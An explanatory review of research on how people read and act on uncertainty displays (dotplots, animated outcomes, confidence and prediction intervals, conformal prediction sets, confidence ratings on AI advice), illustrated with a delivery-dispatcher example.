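The dispatcher can also start from an acceptable risk. *Quantile Dot Plot Example*, on the website of the charting tool Vega, describes a passenger who is willing to miss 2 buses in 20. The passenger counts two dots from the left and gets to the stop by the time shown there. A dispatcher who is willing to be late for 1 customer in 10 counts two dots from the right and promises delivery in about 33 minutes.

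Counting dots is easier than reading a density plot, such as a bell curve, which represents probability as area. *Subtleties of discretized density plots*, a blog post by one of Kay's collaborators, notes that people make errors when they judge areas. However, dots can leave out rare outcomes. The truck has about a 1% chance of taking longer than 39 minutes, and none of the 20 dots represents this. If the gang came back, some runs would have no arrival time, and the display would need a separate column for trucks that never arrive.

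### The bus experiments

Kay and colleagues developed quantile dotplots for OneBusAway, a phone app that predicts when buses will arrive. They first surveyed 172 users, who wanted to know, among other things, how likely a prediction was to change unexpectedly. In an experiment, people estimated probabilities from several kinds of display. With dotplots that had few dots, their estimates had about 1.15 times lower variance than with density plots, which made them 1 to 3 percentage points more precise. This gain is modest, since the standard deviation was only about 7% smaller. People were also more confident in their estimates with dots, though they found density plots more attractive.

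A more precise estimate does not necessarily lead to a better decision. *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making* (Fernandes, Walls and colleagues, 2018) tested this with a game in which online participants chose when to go to the bus stop. They earned coins for time on other activities before leaving and for time at their destination, and lost coins for each minute of waiting. Anyone who missed the bus had to wait for the next one, about half an hour later. After each choice, participants saw when the bus had come.

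The experiment tested nine ways of showing uncertainty against a control display that gave only a single predicted time. People who used dotplots with 50 dots did best, earning 97% of the best possible expected payoff (95% confidence interval 95–98%), 5 percentage points more than the control group (2–8). Their choices were also more consistent. Cumulative plots, in which a rising curve shows the chance that the bus will have arrived by each time, did nearly as well, even though earlier research had suggested that the public finds them difficult. Text such as "80% chance of arriving 5 minutes from now or later" did less well, and the results depended on which probability it stated.

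Wu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization*, show that 97% is less impressive than it seems. They calculated that someone who never looked at the screen and always went to the stop at the same well-chosen time could earn 92.1%, 90.1% and 96.4% of the best possible payoff in the three versions of the game, which used different rewards. If the dotplot users earned 97% in every version, they captured 62%, 70% and 17% of the possible gain from a display. Participants also had little reason to study the display, because using it perfectly was worth less than 30 cents over 40 decisions.

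When Wu and colleagues estimated average earnings over all the decisions, 50 dots ranked only fourth, fourth and eighth in the three versions, and text displays came first in each. Fernandes and colleagues had ranked the displays by the last decision, after practice. This difference doesn't fully explain the conflict, because the 50-dot group led from the beginning in Fernandes and colleagues' estimates. The ranking remains uncertain because Wu and colleagues also used a different statistical model and could not reproduce all the original figures. Their results still give dots some support, since 20 dots came second in all three versions when they measured how much of the available information people's choices reflected.

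### Animated outcomes

A hypothetical outcome plot shows one possible outcome at a time. For the truck, a marker might appear at 22 minutes, then at 31, then at 26, with each value drawn at random from the forecast. The dispatcher estimates the probability from how often the marker passes 30. According to Kay and colleagues, Hullman and colleagues found that people estimated some probabilities more accurately from these animations than from error bars or violin plots (mirrored density plots).

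Animation is especially useful when outcomes are linked. Suppose two trucks each have an 80% chance of being on time. If they face separate hazards, the chance that both are on time is 64%, but if the same traffic jam would delay both, it could be as high as 80%. Separate dotplots for the two trucks look the same in both cases. If each frame of an animation shows one possible pair of arrivals, the supervisor can see whether the trucks tend to be late at the same time.

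The drawback is that the dispatcher needs time to form a precise estimate. If the dispatcher counts successes over 20 frames of an 80% forecast, the estimate has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. After 100 frames, which take 50 seconds at two frames a second, the error is still 4 points.

*Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions* (Kale et al., 2020) experimentally compared animations, 20-dot plots, density plots and intervals. Participants managed a fantasy sports team and decided whether to pay for a new player who would improve their chance of winning a prize. This is a threshold decision like the dispatcher's, because hiring was worthwhile only if the chance of winning with the new player was above 81.5%. Participants also estimated how likely the team was to score more with the player than without.

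Wu and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that participants' estimates retained the most information with dots and the least with animations, perhaps because people stopped watching too soon. Participants' hiring decisions were better than their estimates implied, and fairly close to the best possible. One reason may be that the probability they were asked to estimate was not the one they needed for the decision, and was harder to read from the plots. *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (2020) concludes more broadly from the experiment that the best display for understanding the size of an effect may not be the best for making a decision.

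### Confidence in a language model's prose

A language model can communicate confidence without stating a probability, because readers form an impression from the way it writes. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) compared this impression with the model's token probabilities. In the study, 301 participants read answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o, and estimated the chance that each answer was correct. Most of the questions were too specialised for participants to rely on their own knowledge.

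Participants given the models' ordinary explanations generally overestimated how often the models were right and could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Their estimates had an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' token probabilities. The token probabilities therefore contained useful information about the models' accuracy that the explanations did not convey.

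In a further experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations and began each with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Participants' confidence rose strongly with the certainty of the phrase. Longer explanations also made them more confident, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for a bare statement like "I am not sure that the answer is [B]". A detailed justification from an agent can therefore raise a supervisor's confidence as a higher stated probability would, even if the agent's work is no better.

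The researchers then kept only the cases in which the phrase happened to match the model's token probability, to simulate a model that chooses its words to fit that probability. Participants' estimates here were better calibrated and better at separating right from wrong answers. Their own answers to the questions did not improve, because someone who suspects an answer is wrong still needs to know a better one. A supervisor, however, can abort a task or ask for a check without knowing the right answer.

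Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, studied a task closer to supervision. A person describes the pieces of a puzzle, and an AI partner, GPT-4.1, picks out the pieces and places them on a board the person cannot see. The 210 participants read recorded conversations and said how confident the AI sounded, how likely it was to have chosen the right piece, and whether they would accept the move. The AI was right in only 36% of the moves. Each participant saw one of five versions:

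| What participants saw | Apparent confidence (0–100) | Correct moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 85.5 | 79% | 78% |
| Message plus a precise description of the piece | 85.7 | 79% | 57% |
| The same, with doubt expressed only on wrong moves | 58.5 | 74% | 36% |
| The same, with doubt expressed when the AI's own uncertainty was high | 56.6 | 60% | 50% |
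| Original message plus a view of the board | 83.3 | 65% | 30% |

With the original messages, participants accepted right and wrong moves almost equally often. A precise description of the chosen piece let participants compare it with what they had asked for, which reduced misuse by 21 percentage points without making the AI sound less confident. Expressions of doubt reduced misuse further, to about the same level as when participants could see the board. But the researchers had to know which moves were wrong to add these expressions, which they put on about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones.

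A real system has to rely on its own uncertainty, which was almost useless here. Of the moves marked as doubtful, 69% were wrong, but 64% of all moves were wrong, so marking them at random would have done nearly as well. These doubts made the AI sound just as unsure as well-placed doubts did, but they also put participants off good moves. Compared with descriptions alone, they would prevent about 4 wrong moves in every 100 and lose about 7 correct ones. Poelitz and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in how well participants separated right from wrong moves with these doubts and with descriptions alone, so the harm is less certain than the lack of benefit.

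### Formats tested on supervisors

Experiments on supervising machines have mostly tested the simpler formats. Conlon and colleagues tested verbal labels on people who could take over from a robot, and Pharmer and colleagues showed percentages to students steering a ship with automated advice. The displays described by Cha and colleagues showed that there was uncertainty but not how much. None of these experiments compared a word, a percentage and a frequency for the same forecast, so they do not show which format a supervisor would use best.

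The evidence for quantile dotplots and hypothetical outcome plots comes from studies involving bus passengers and fantasy sports, while the evidence on probability words and rain forecasts comes from questioning members of the public. Among the studies of language-model text, the one by Poelitz and colleagues is closest to supervision, but its participants judged recordings, and their choices did not affect what the AI did next.

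The bus game resembles a dispatcher's work in that people make repeated decisions from a small screen with little time. But its players always learned when the bus had come, and those with the best displays improved by about 5 percentage points with practice. A dispatcher who holds a truck gets no such feedback. Supervisors also often work from maps, where dots would take up space needed for vehicles and routes. *Evaluating judgment of spatial correlation in visual displays of scalar field distributions* (2025) notes that designers have fewer options when a display must show both the underlying data and its uncertainty.

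## How people read confidence intervals, prediction intervals and prediction sets

A screen can show a range beside a forecast without making clear what the range is for. Suppose the doughnut truck has made 100 deliveries on the same route, with an average time of 20 minutes and a standard deviation of 5. Two very different 95% intervals follow from this record:

- **Confidence interval for the average:** 20 ± 1.98 × 5/√100, or about 19 to 21 minutes.
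- **Prediction interval for the next run:** 20 ± 1.98 × 5 × √(1 + 1/100), or about 10 to 30 minutes, if the times follow a bell curve.

The confidence interval estimates a fixed unknown quantity, the truck's average time over an endless series of such runs. More data narrows it, and after 10,000 runs it would be about 19.9 to 20.1 minutes. The prediction interval would still be about 10 to 30 minutes, because more data doesn't reduce the variation between single runs.

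Suppose a customer wants the doughnuts within 23 minutes, and the screen shows "20 minutes (95% interval: 19–21)". A dispatcher who takes this as the range for tonight's run will think a late delivery very unlikely and authorise the run. But the chance of arriving on time is 73%, and only about 16% of runs take between 19 and 21 minutes. If a success is worth 10 and a failure costs 40, authorising a run is worthwhile only when the chance of success is above 80%, and this run loses about 3.7 on average.

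The opposite mistake, using prediction intervals to judge averages, matters when someone compares routes. Suppose 100 runs on a second route averaged 22 minutes, with the same spread. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in averages is 0.6 to 3.4 minutes, so the first route is almost certainly faster in the long run. Someone who looked only at the prediction intervals, 10–30 and 12–32 minutes, could think the routes were equally good because the intervals overlap almost completely. A manager planning a year of deliveries should use the first route, though for a single delivery it has only about a 61% chance of being faster.

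### The dispute over what people understand

Confidence intervals are hard to interpret even when they are labeled correctly. A 95% confidence level means that if many researchers each collected data and calculated an interval, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true average. It isn't the probability that one particular interval, such as 19 to 21, contains that average.

Hoekstra, Morey and colleagues (2014), in *Robust misinterpretation of confidence intervals*, asked 442 students and 120 researchers in psychology about a 95% confidence interval for a mean that ran from 0.1 to 0.4. The participants judged six statements, including these four:

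- The true mean has at least a 95% probability of being above 0.
- There is a 95% probability that the true mean is between 0.1 and 0.4.
- We can be 95% confident that the true mean is between 0.1 and 0.4.
- If we repeated the experiment many times, the true mean would fall between 0.1 and 0.4 in 95% of them.

Hoekstra and colleagues counted all six statements as false. The last of these four is wrong however it is read, because the true mean doesn't change from one experiment to the next. Both students and researchers accepted more than three of the six on average. Researchers did hardly any better than students who had never studied statistical inference, and people who reported more experience with statistics did no better than those who reported less.

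Miller and Ulrich objected that some of the statements are acceptable if "probability" is used in one of its everyday senses. In their view, being 95% confident in a claim means that it comes from a large collection of claims, 95% of which are true, and that we have no other basis for judging this one. They also quoted well-known statisticians whose textbooks use similar wording.

Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015), in *Continued misinterpretation of confidence intervals*, replied that there often is another basis, because the interval's width is informative. Suppose the truck has made only 10 runs, and the true standard deviation is 5 minutes. If those runs happen to have a standard deviation of 3.5, the 95% interval is the average plus or minus 2.5 minutes. If they happen to have a standard deviation of 7, it is plus or minus 5. Both are called 95% intervals, but intervals as narrow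 as the first contain the true average about 89% of the time, and intervals as wide as the second 99.8% of the time. A dispatcher doesn't know the true standard deviation, but Morey and colleagues show that, whatever width someone picks as the dividing line, the narrower intervals contain the true value less than 95% of the time and the wider ones more.

They also checked the original answers to see whether people had meant what Miller and Ulrich suggested. Someone with that interpretation should have accepted the first five statements and rejected the sixth, about repeating the experiment. Only 7 of 151 non-student respondents did so, and 63% accepted the sixth. Many respondents also gave inconsistent answers. If the true mean has a 95% probability of being between 0.1 and 0.4, it must have at least a 95% probability of being above 0, but only 51% of the non-students who accepted the first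 claim accepted the second.

García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana criticised the questionnaire because it had only false statements and no "don't know" option, so it couldn't distinguish people who hold a wrong belief from people who guess or tend to agree. They repeated the survey with first-year and master's students and added two statements that they considered correct. The first-year students, who had never heard of confidence intervals, accepted these and the false statements equally often. The master's students were more inclined to accept the correct ones, though they still accepted many of the others. The researchers concluded that misinterpretation is less common than the original survey suggested. *Improving the Interpretation of Confidence and Credible Intervals* (Hoekstra, Morey and Wagenmakers, 2018) interprets the same results as further evidence of widespread misunderstanding.

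More data of this kind would not settle the disagreement. One of the added "correct" statements was that there is a 95% chance that this particular interval contains the mean. Morey and colleagues reject applying the procedure's 95% rate to a single interval, so they would mark the students who accepted that statement as wrong. The survey does show that many people cannot give the formal definition, and textbooks are unlikely to help them. Hoekstra, Morey and Wagenmakers checked 23 introductory books and found that 21 contained at least one statement they classed as a fallacy, and only 4 gave a correct definition.

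### When a misreading changes a decision

Someone who gets the formal definition of a confidence interval wrong can still make a good decision. With 100 runs, the observed spread is usually close to the true one, so the problem with narrow and wide intervals nearly disappears. A Bayesian credible interval, which combines the data with a prior belief, does mean what most people think a confidence interval means, and Hoekstra, Morey and Wagenmakers note that the two can have the same numerical values under some conditions. A dispatcher who thinks there is a 95% chance that the truck's average is between 19 and 21 minutes would probably act as a statistician would.

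The formal mistake does more harm when the dispatcher knows something that the interval leaves out. If workers closed a lane yesterday, the interval is still 19 to 21 minutes. Anyone who treats the 95% as a complete summary of the evidence will then give the closure too little weight.

None of the six survey statements tested whether people confuse the average with the next run, the mistake that loses money in the 23-minute example. Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman tested this in 2020 by showing participants the results of a treatment with either 95% confidence intervals or 95% prediction intervals. Those who saw confidence intervals overestimated how much the treatment would help and offered to pay more for it. In a second experiment, drawing confidence intervals on a wider axis reduced the error, but prediction intervals and animated outcomes reduced it more. Participants who saw confidence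 intervals were misled without having to define them. They saw two short bars far apart and underestimated how much single outcomes vary.

A prediction interval is therefore the better choice for a supervisor who authorises one run at a time, but people can misread it too. Joslyn and colleagues showed members of the public temperature forecasts that gave an interval for a single value, such as tomorrow's high. When the interval appeared as a bracket on a picture, some people took its ends for the day's high and low, and so read an uncertain forecast of one number as a definite forecast of two. A dispatcher could similarly read "15–33 minutes" on a screen as the times of the first and last deliveries. A sentence such as "this delivery could take anywhere from 15 to 33 minutes" makes that misreading less likely.

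People misread the hurricane forecast cone in a similar way. The US National Hurricane Center draws the cone around a storm's predicted path, wide enough that the storm's centre should stay inside about two-thirds of the time. The cone widens because forecasts for later days are less certain, but in experiments by Ruginski, Padilla and colleagues, viewers tended to think that the storm itself would grow. People also treat the cone's edge as a boundary between danger and safety, although the storm's centre can leave the cone and its winds can extend well beyond it. A map showing a widening band around a robot's planned path could cause both errors, since supervisors are used to map shapes that represent physical areas.

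### Conformal prediction

The interval from 10 to 30 minutes depends on delivery times following a bell curve, which they rarely do, because a truck can be an hour late but not an hour early. Conformal prediction builds intervals without assuming any particular curve. It uses only a forecasting program's past errors, so it works with any such program, including a neural network that nobody fully understands.

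Here is the procedure for a 90% interval around the truck's arrival time:

1. Collect past trips that played no part in building the forecasting program. Suppose there are 19.
2. For each trip, work out how many minutes the forecast was off, in either direction, and sort the errors from smallest to largest. Suppose they are 0.5, 1, 1, 1.5, 2, 2, 2.5, 3, 3, 3.5, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 15.
3. Multiply the number of trips plus one by the desired coverage and round up. Here 20 × 0.9 = 18, so take the 18th error, which is 9 minutes.
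4. Add and subtract this error from each new forecast. If the program predicts 24 minutes for tonight, the interval is 15 to 33.

Tonight's trip will add a twentieth error to the list. If nothing sets tonight apart from the earlier trips, its error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places when the errors are ranked by size. In 18 of those places it is no larger than 9 minutes, so the interval contains the arrival time with at least 90% probability.

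The condition that nothing sets the new case apart is called exchangeability, which *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) defines as the joint distribution staying the same when the cases are reordered in any way. New tyres, a change of season or the return of the motorcycle gang would break it. Dispatchers can also break it. If they held the truck on every foggy night, none of the 19 trips took place in fog, and the interval's guarantee does not cover the first foggy night when someone lets the truck go.

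The same procedure can produce a prediction set, which is a list of possible answers instead of a range. Suppose a drone helps look for the gang by labelling vehicles in photographs, and its program gives each label a probability. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, describe the usual measure of error here, which is one minus the probability the program gave the correct label. For nine photographs with known answers, the program might give the correct label probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.10. For 80% coverage, the cutoff is the eighth smallest error (10 × 0.8 = 8), which is 0.70. The set for a new photograph therefore includes every label with a probability of at least 0.30.

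| New photograph | Motorcycle | Bicycle | Scooter | Car | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.01 | Motorcycle |
| Dusk | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.05 | Motorcycle, bicycle |
| Fog | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.20 | Empty |

The prediction set grows as the program's uncertainty increases, so its length indicates how uncertain the program is. The empty set in the last row looks like a fault, and designers usually change the rule so that every set has at least one label.

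Conformal calibration can produce prediction sets even for software agents that do not provide probabilities. In *Black-Box Reliability Certification*, the model answers the same question several times, and its different answers are ranked by how often they appear. The prediction set contains the top M answers, and calibration makes M large enough to reach the desired coverage. The set may contain only one answer for an easy question and several for a hard one.

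### Why the guarantee is an average

The 90% is an average over all trips. Suppose four nights in five are clear, and the truck's intervals contain the arrival time on 97% of those nights but on only 62% of foggy nights. Overall coverage is then 0.8 × 97% + 0.2 × 62% = 90%. A dispatcher who relies on the 90% on a foggy night will greatly overestimate the chance that the interval contains the arrival time, and foggy nights may well be when the forecast matters most.

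The guarantee is also an average over the different sets of past trips that could have been used. A different set of 19 trips would give a different 18th error, and so a wider or narrower interval. With only 19 trips, the finished system's long-run coverage has a standard deviation of almost 7 percentage points around 90%, compared with about 1 point with 1,000 trips.

Specialists can make this mistake too. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) gives the example of a program that narrows a diagnosis to two diseases at the 95% confidence level, and explains this as a 95% probability that the patient has one of the two. Hoekstra and colleagues counted the same inference, from how often a procedure is right to the probability in a single case, as false in their survey. The mistake matters more here than in the survey, because the clinician is seeing the patient and often knows something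 that makes this case unlike the average one.

Designers can check for uneven coverage across groups they think of in advance, but not for conditions missing from their records. Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) ran such a check on 25,000 photographs in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, with a target coverage of 95%. Coverage was between 94.6% and 97.8% for every range of set sizes, so a long list was about as likely to include the correct label as a short one.

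### Acting on a range or a list

A supervisor has to choose one action, but neither an interval nor a set specifies which. One rule is to prepare for the worst by finding the worst outcome within the set for each action, then choosing the action whose worst outcome is best. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) describes this rule formally, calls it a natural instinct, and considers what guarantee would justify it.

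The rule can be far too cautious. If the truck with an average of 20 minutes and a prediction interval from 10 to 30 has a deadline of 28 minutes, the worst time in the interval is late, so a dispatcher following the rule would hold the truck. But the chance of arriving on time is about 95%, and authorising the run is worth about 7 on average. The dispatcher can't tell from a 95% interval alone which side of an 80% threshold the run falls on, unless the deadline lies outside the interval. The dispatcher could estimate this from the interval's position and a guess about the shape of the distribution, but the system already had the probability and could have displayed it.

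In *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that the value of prediction sets for human decisions is still hard to establish because it is unclear how a coverage guarantee relates to people's goals and strategies. A designer also has to pick a coverage level, and no single level is right for everyone.

*Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) simulates two extreme users. An expert always finds the correct label if the set contains it, while a guesser picks from the set at random. Suppose a program can offer sets of two labels with 90% coverage or sets of seven with 98%. Switching from the short sets to the long ones raises the expert's accuracy from 90% to 98% but lowers the guesser's from 45% to 14%, even though the coverage guarantee is stronger for both. Real supervisors fall somewhere between the two, and are probably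 closer to the guesser when they're tired or new to the task.

### What people do with prediction sets

Cresswell and colleagues ran a preregistered trial with 450 people, 50 in each of nine groups. Participants named objects in photographs that appeared for about a fifth of a second, identified the emotion in Reddit comments, or classified names in sentences from Wikipedia. For each task, one group had no help, one saw the program's three most likely labels in no particular order, and one saw a conformal set with about the same coverage as the three labels. Participants knew how often the list contained the right answer and learned the correct answer after each choice.

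| | Objects | Emotions | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of possible labels | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Program's accuracy with one answer | 83% | 67% | 91% |
| Average size of conformal set | 1.68 | 2.49 | 1.82 |
| Gain in accuracy over no help (Cohen's d) | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gain in accuracy over three labels (Cohen's d) | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

Cohen's d is the difference between two group averages divided by the spread among individuals, and 0.5 is a medium effect. All six gains were statistically significant. In the emotion task, people were right 59% of the time with conformal sets and 55% with three labels. Conformal sets made people clearly faster only in the task with names.

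People did best when the set had a single label. In a further experiment, Cresswell and colleagues changed the procedure for the emotion task so that coverage stayed the same but the average set grew from 2.49 labels to 2.77. People's accuracy fell from 59% to 57%, mainly because fewer sets had one label. Much of the benefit may therefore come from cases where the program gives one answer, which it never does with a list of three. No group in the trial saw the program's best answer with its probability, which is the ordinary alternative, so the trial can't show that sets work better than that. On emotions and names, people with conformal sets were less accurate than the program's best answer.

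Zhang and colleagues compared conformal sets with more ordinary ways of showing a prediction. They recruited 600 people to label photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 possible labels. Each participant labelled 16 photographs with one of four displays: no prediction, the most likely label with its probability, the ten most likely labels with their probabilities, or a conformal set. Slightly more than half of the conformal sets had at most one label, but nearly 5% had more than 60.

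With ordinary photographs, people were less accurate with sets than with the displays of likely labels. The program's first answer was right 82.5% of the time on these photographs, so a longer list added little information and took longer to read. People did better with sets on photographs that Zhang and colleagues had damaged with heavy blur, frost or snow, which were unlike anything in the calibration data. The damage made the program's top answers less accurate and their probabilities less reliable, but the sets grew longer and so still usually contained the right label.

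Sets thus helped most when their formal guarantee no longer applied. Coverage held up because this version of the method happened to adapt well to blur and frost, but it might not adapt well to other kinds of change. Participants did not seem to notice the benefit. When asked how much they would pay to use their display again, they offered roughly the same amount for every display and, if anything, undervalued the sets.

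The two experiments conflict less than their titles suggest. Cresswell and colleagues compared short sets with fixed lists of three, in tasks with 10 or 20 labels. Zhang and colleagues compared sets that were sometimes very large with displays that included probabilities. Identifying one of a dozen known faults is closer to the first case, and interpreting whatever a drone's camera might find is closer to the second. In both studies, members of the public chose labels. Cresswell and colleagues point out that their trial did not test conformal intervals for quantities or for events over time, which is the kind of forecast a dispatcher gets for an arrival.

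One way to limit misuse is to let people choose only from the set. Straitouri and Rodriguez compared this restriction with a free choice among 16 labels, and their results suggest that people are more accurate with the restriction when the program is well calibrated. However, the supervisor can no longer override the program, so whenever the set lacks the right answer, the supervisor will be wrong, even if the mistake is obvious from the picture.

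### Counting reliance on a set

A person can accept or refuse a single recommendation, which is either right or wrong. A prediction set adds another way to fail, because someone can rightly trust the set and still pick the wrong item from it.

| | Person picks from the set | Person picks something else |
|---|---|---|
| Set contains the right answer | Right, or wrong through a bad choice within the set | Wrong (disuse) |
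| Set lacks the right answer | Wrong (misuse) | Right, or wrong in a new way |

In the trial by Cresswell and colleagues, people given conformal sets chose an answer from the set 95% of the time for objects, 92% for emotions and 99% for names, close to the stated coverage of 94%, 92% and 98%. Cresswell and colleagues suggest that the varying size of the sets may have helped people judge when to trust them. But these similar rates don't show that people went outside the set when it lacked the right answer. Someone who ignored the set at random 8% of the time would also match a coverage of 92%, yet the sets they ignored would nearly always have contained the right answer.

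The emotion task also shows that counting how often people accept a set can miss many errors. People picked from the set 92% of the time but were right only 59% of the time, so at least 33 of every 100 answers were wrong choices from within the set. The set lacked the right answer in only about 8 cases in 100, so most of these errors occurred when the right answer was among the options. A warning about over-reliance would not have prevented them, but a shorter set or some information about how the options differ might have.

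The order of the options can contribute to such errors. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) gave people an AI system's two best answers to hard questions and examined the cases in which they failed to benefit from a correct suggestion. On two sets of reasoning and science questions, the correct answer in these cases was often the second one, which suggests that people focused on the first and discounted the second. The paper counts these failures as under-reliance, but on some of these questions people may have relied heavily on the AI's incorrect first answer.

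Total scores can also mislead because they can rise when people simply follow advice more often. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested four ways of presenting single recommendations from an AI system that was right 75% of the time. It used a measure developed by Schoeffer and colleagues, which counts following correct advice separately from overriding wrong advice. Together, these made up 61.8% of cases with the plainest display and 66.9% with the fullest. But people had only followed the advice more often, without getting better at telling good advice from bad. Prediction sets could produce the same kind of gain, so a fair test would report separately how often people choose an answer outside the set when the set contains the right answer and when it doesn't.

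## Accepting or overriding advice that comes with a confidence rating

A confidence rating on each piece of advice can change how readily a supervisor accepts the advice, or it can help the supervisor choose which cases to check by showing which are most likely to be wrong. Only checking brings in new information, so the two uses can have opposite effects on accuracy.

Suppose a program chooses between two routes for each of 100 deliveries, and 75 of its choices are correct. It rates 40 choices as low confidence, of which 22 are correct, and the other 60 as high confidence, of which 53 are correct. A dispatcher who checks a choice finds the correct route 80% of the time.

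| What the dispatcher does | Right, high confidence (of 60) | Right, low confidence (of 40) | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 53 | 22 | 75 |
| Overrides every low-confidence choice | 53 | 18 | 71 |
| Checks every low-confidence choice | 53 | 32 | 85 |
| Checks 40 choices at random | 51 | 26 | 77 |
| Checks everything | 48 | 32 | 80 |

Overriding every low-confidence choice results in four fewer correct deliveries because those choices are still right more often than wrong. When there are two options and both kinds of error are equally bad, reversing a choice without further evidence helps only if the original choice has less than a 50% chance of being right. A well-calibrated program that always picks the more probable option never gives a rating that low.

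The calculation changes when the alternative is to do nothing. Suppose the same 100 pieces of advice are recommendations to send out the doughnut truck. A successful run gains 10, a failed run loses 40, and holding the truck gains and loses nothing. Sending the truck every time loses 250, while sending it only on the 60 high-confidence recommendations gains 250. The low-confidence runs succeed 55% of the time, below the 80% needed to break even, so the dispatcher should refuse them all unless a check is available.

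Checking helps in the delivery example because the dispatcher does better than the program on the program's low-confidence cases. If the dispatcher were also right on only 55% of those, checking would leave the total at 75.

### Rejecting low-confidence advice as a rule

The best-known evidence in favour of confidence ratings comes from *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006), in which 30 instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a motion simulator. A neural-network decision aid helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Fifteen of the pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, and the other 15 saw a continually updated display of its confidence.

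The pilots who saw updated confidence ratings had significantly fewer icing-related stalls. They also estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely and were more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when it did not work. Few studies of confidence ratings have measured such a serious outcome or tested people with so much experience of the task.

Many of these pilots reported that they always disagreed with low-confidence advice. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, explain that this worked in the simulator because the aid was correct on 89% of trials when its confidence was high, but on only 25% when its confidence was low. With two possible answers, rejecting all the low-confidence advice would be right on 75% of those trials, and would be disuse (rejecting correct advice) on the other 25%.

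A rating that identifies advice worse than a coin toss is unusually valuable, and a designer who knew about the 25% could have made the aid recommend the opposite. In the delivery example, the pilots' rule would lower the total from 75 to 71. McGuirl and Sarter's result is therefore weaker evidence for the value of ratings that distinguish good advice from worse advice that is still usually right.

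### Changed behaviour without better accuracy

Tatasciore and colleagues tested that more common situation. In their experiment, 131 students each completed 200 missions, choosing between two unmanned vehicles as in the experiment by Gegoff and colleagues. The program that advised them, again called the Recommender, was right 75% of the time. Participants had 25 seconds to decide and then learned whether they and the program had been right.

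For 67 of the participants, each recommendation was labeled either "highly confident" or "somewhat confident". They learned in training that these labels meant a 90% and a 60% chance of being correct, respectively. The figures were accurate. In every 100 missions, 45 of the 50 "highly confident" recommendations and 30 of the 50 "somewhat confident" ones were correct. The other 64 participants saw no labels.

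| | Correct advice accepted (hits) | Wrong advice rejected (correct rejections) |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | 88% | 73% |
| Labels, all missions | 89% | 72% |
| Labels, "somewhat confident" missions | 87% | 74% |
| Labels, "highly confident" missions | 91% | 64% |

Participants clearly used the labels. When the label was "highly confident", they accepted more advice, both correct and wrong, and decided in about 10 seconds instead of 12. They accepted 36% of wrong advice (misuse), compared with 26%, and rejected 9% of correct advice (disuse), compared with 13%. But their ability to tell correct advice from wrong did not differ significantly between the two labels, and the groups with and without labels did about equally well overall.

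The averages suggest that the labels could have improved accuracy only slightly. Participants without labels chose the better vehicle in about 84% of missions, and those with labels in about 85%. In practice missions without any advice, participants had already chosen correctly 82–84% of the time. Someone who accepted every "highly confident" recommendation and decided the rest with 83% accuracy would be right in 86% or 87% of missions. An improvement of two or three percentage points would be hard to detect in a study of this size.

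Tatasciore and colleagues did not find that a low rating prompted closer scrutiny, though they had expected it to, especially with a display that showed how the Recommender had reached its figures. On "somewhat confident" missions, participants rejected 74% of wrong advice with the simpler display and 75% with the fuller one.

In *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, Spain and Bliss (2009) found a similar shift among 41 students who looked for hidden targets in simulated radar images. Each image appeared for one second, and then an aid gave its confidence that the image contained a target as 75%, 50% or 25%. Targets were present as often as these ratings indicated. With clear images, participants reported a target 77% of the time when the aid's confidence was 75%, 52% of the time when it was 50%, and 34% of the time when it was 25%.

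False alarms also rose with confidence. Participants reported a target in 63% of the empty images at the 75% level, but in 26% at the 25% level. Some rise is reasonable, because a person who knows that a target is probably present should need less evidence to report one. Spain and Bliss compare the rise to automation bias, in which people substitute a machine's cue for their own judgement, but participants seem to have relied on the aid too little. At the 75% level, they were right on about 70% of the clear images, whereas always answering "target" would have been right on 75%.

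Earlier work cited by Poelitz and colleagues found a similar effect for hedged language. Ratings also influence how sure people feel about their own decisions, so a supervisor's confidence is not an independent check on the system's. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants rated their confidence 0.2 to 0.4 points higher on a 7-point scale when the AI's certainty was high, whatever explanation they saw.

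### How well the ratings separate right from wrong

A confidence rating that barely distinguishes correct advice from wrong advice cannot help much, however people use it. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested this by varying how well an AI's confidence distinguished its correct answers from its wrong ones, while keeping its accuracy fixed. Their 110 participants watched three-second animations of coloured dots and chose the most common of four colours. They stated their own confidence, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and could then change their answer. Each participant completed 100 trials and learned the correct answer after each one.

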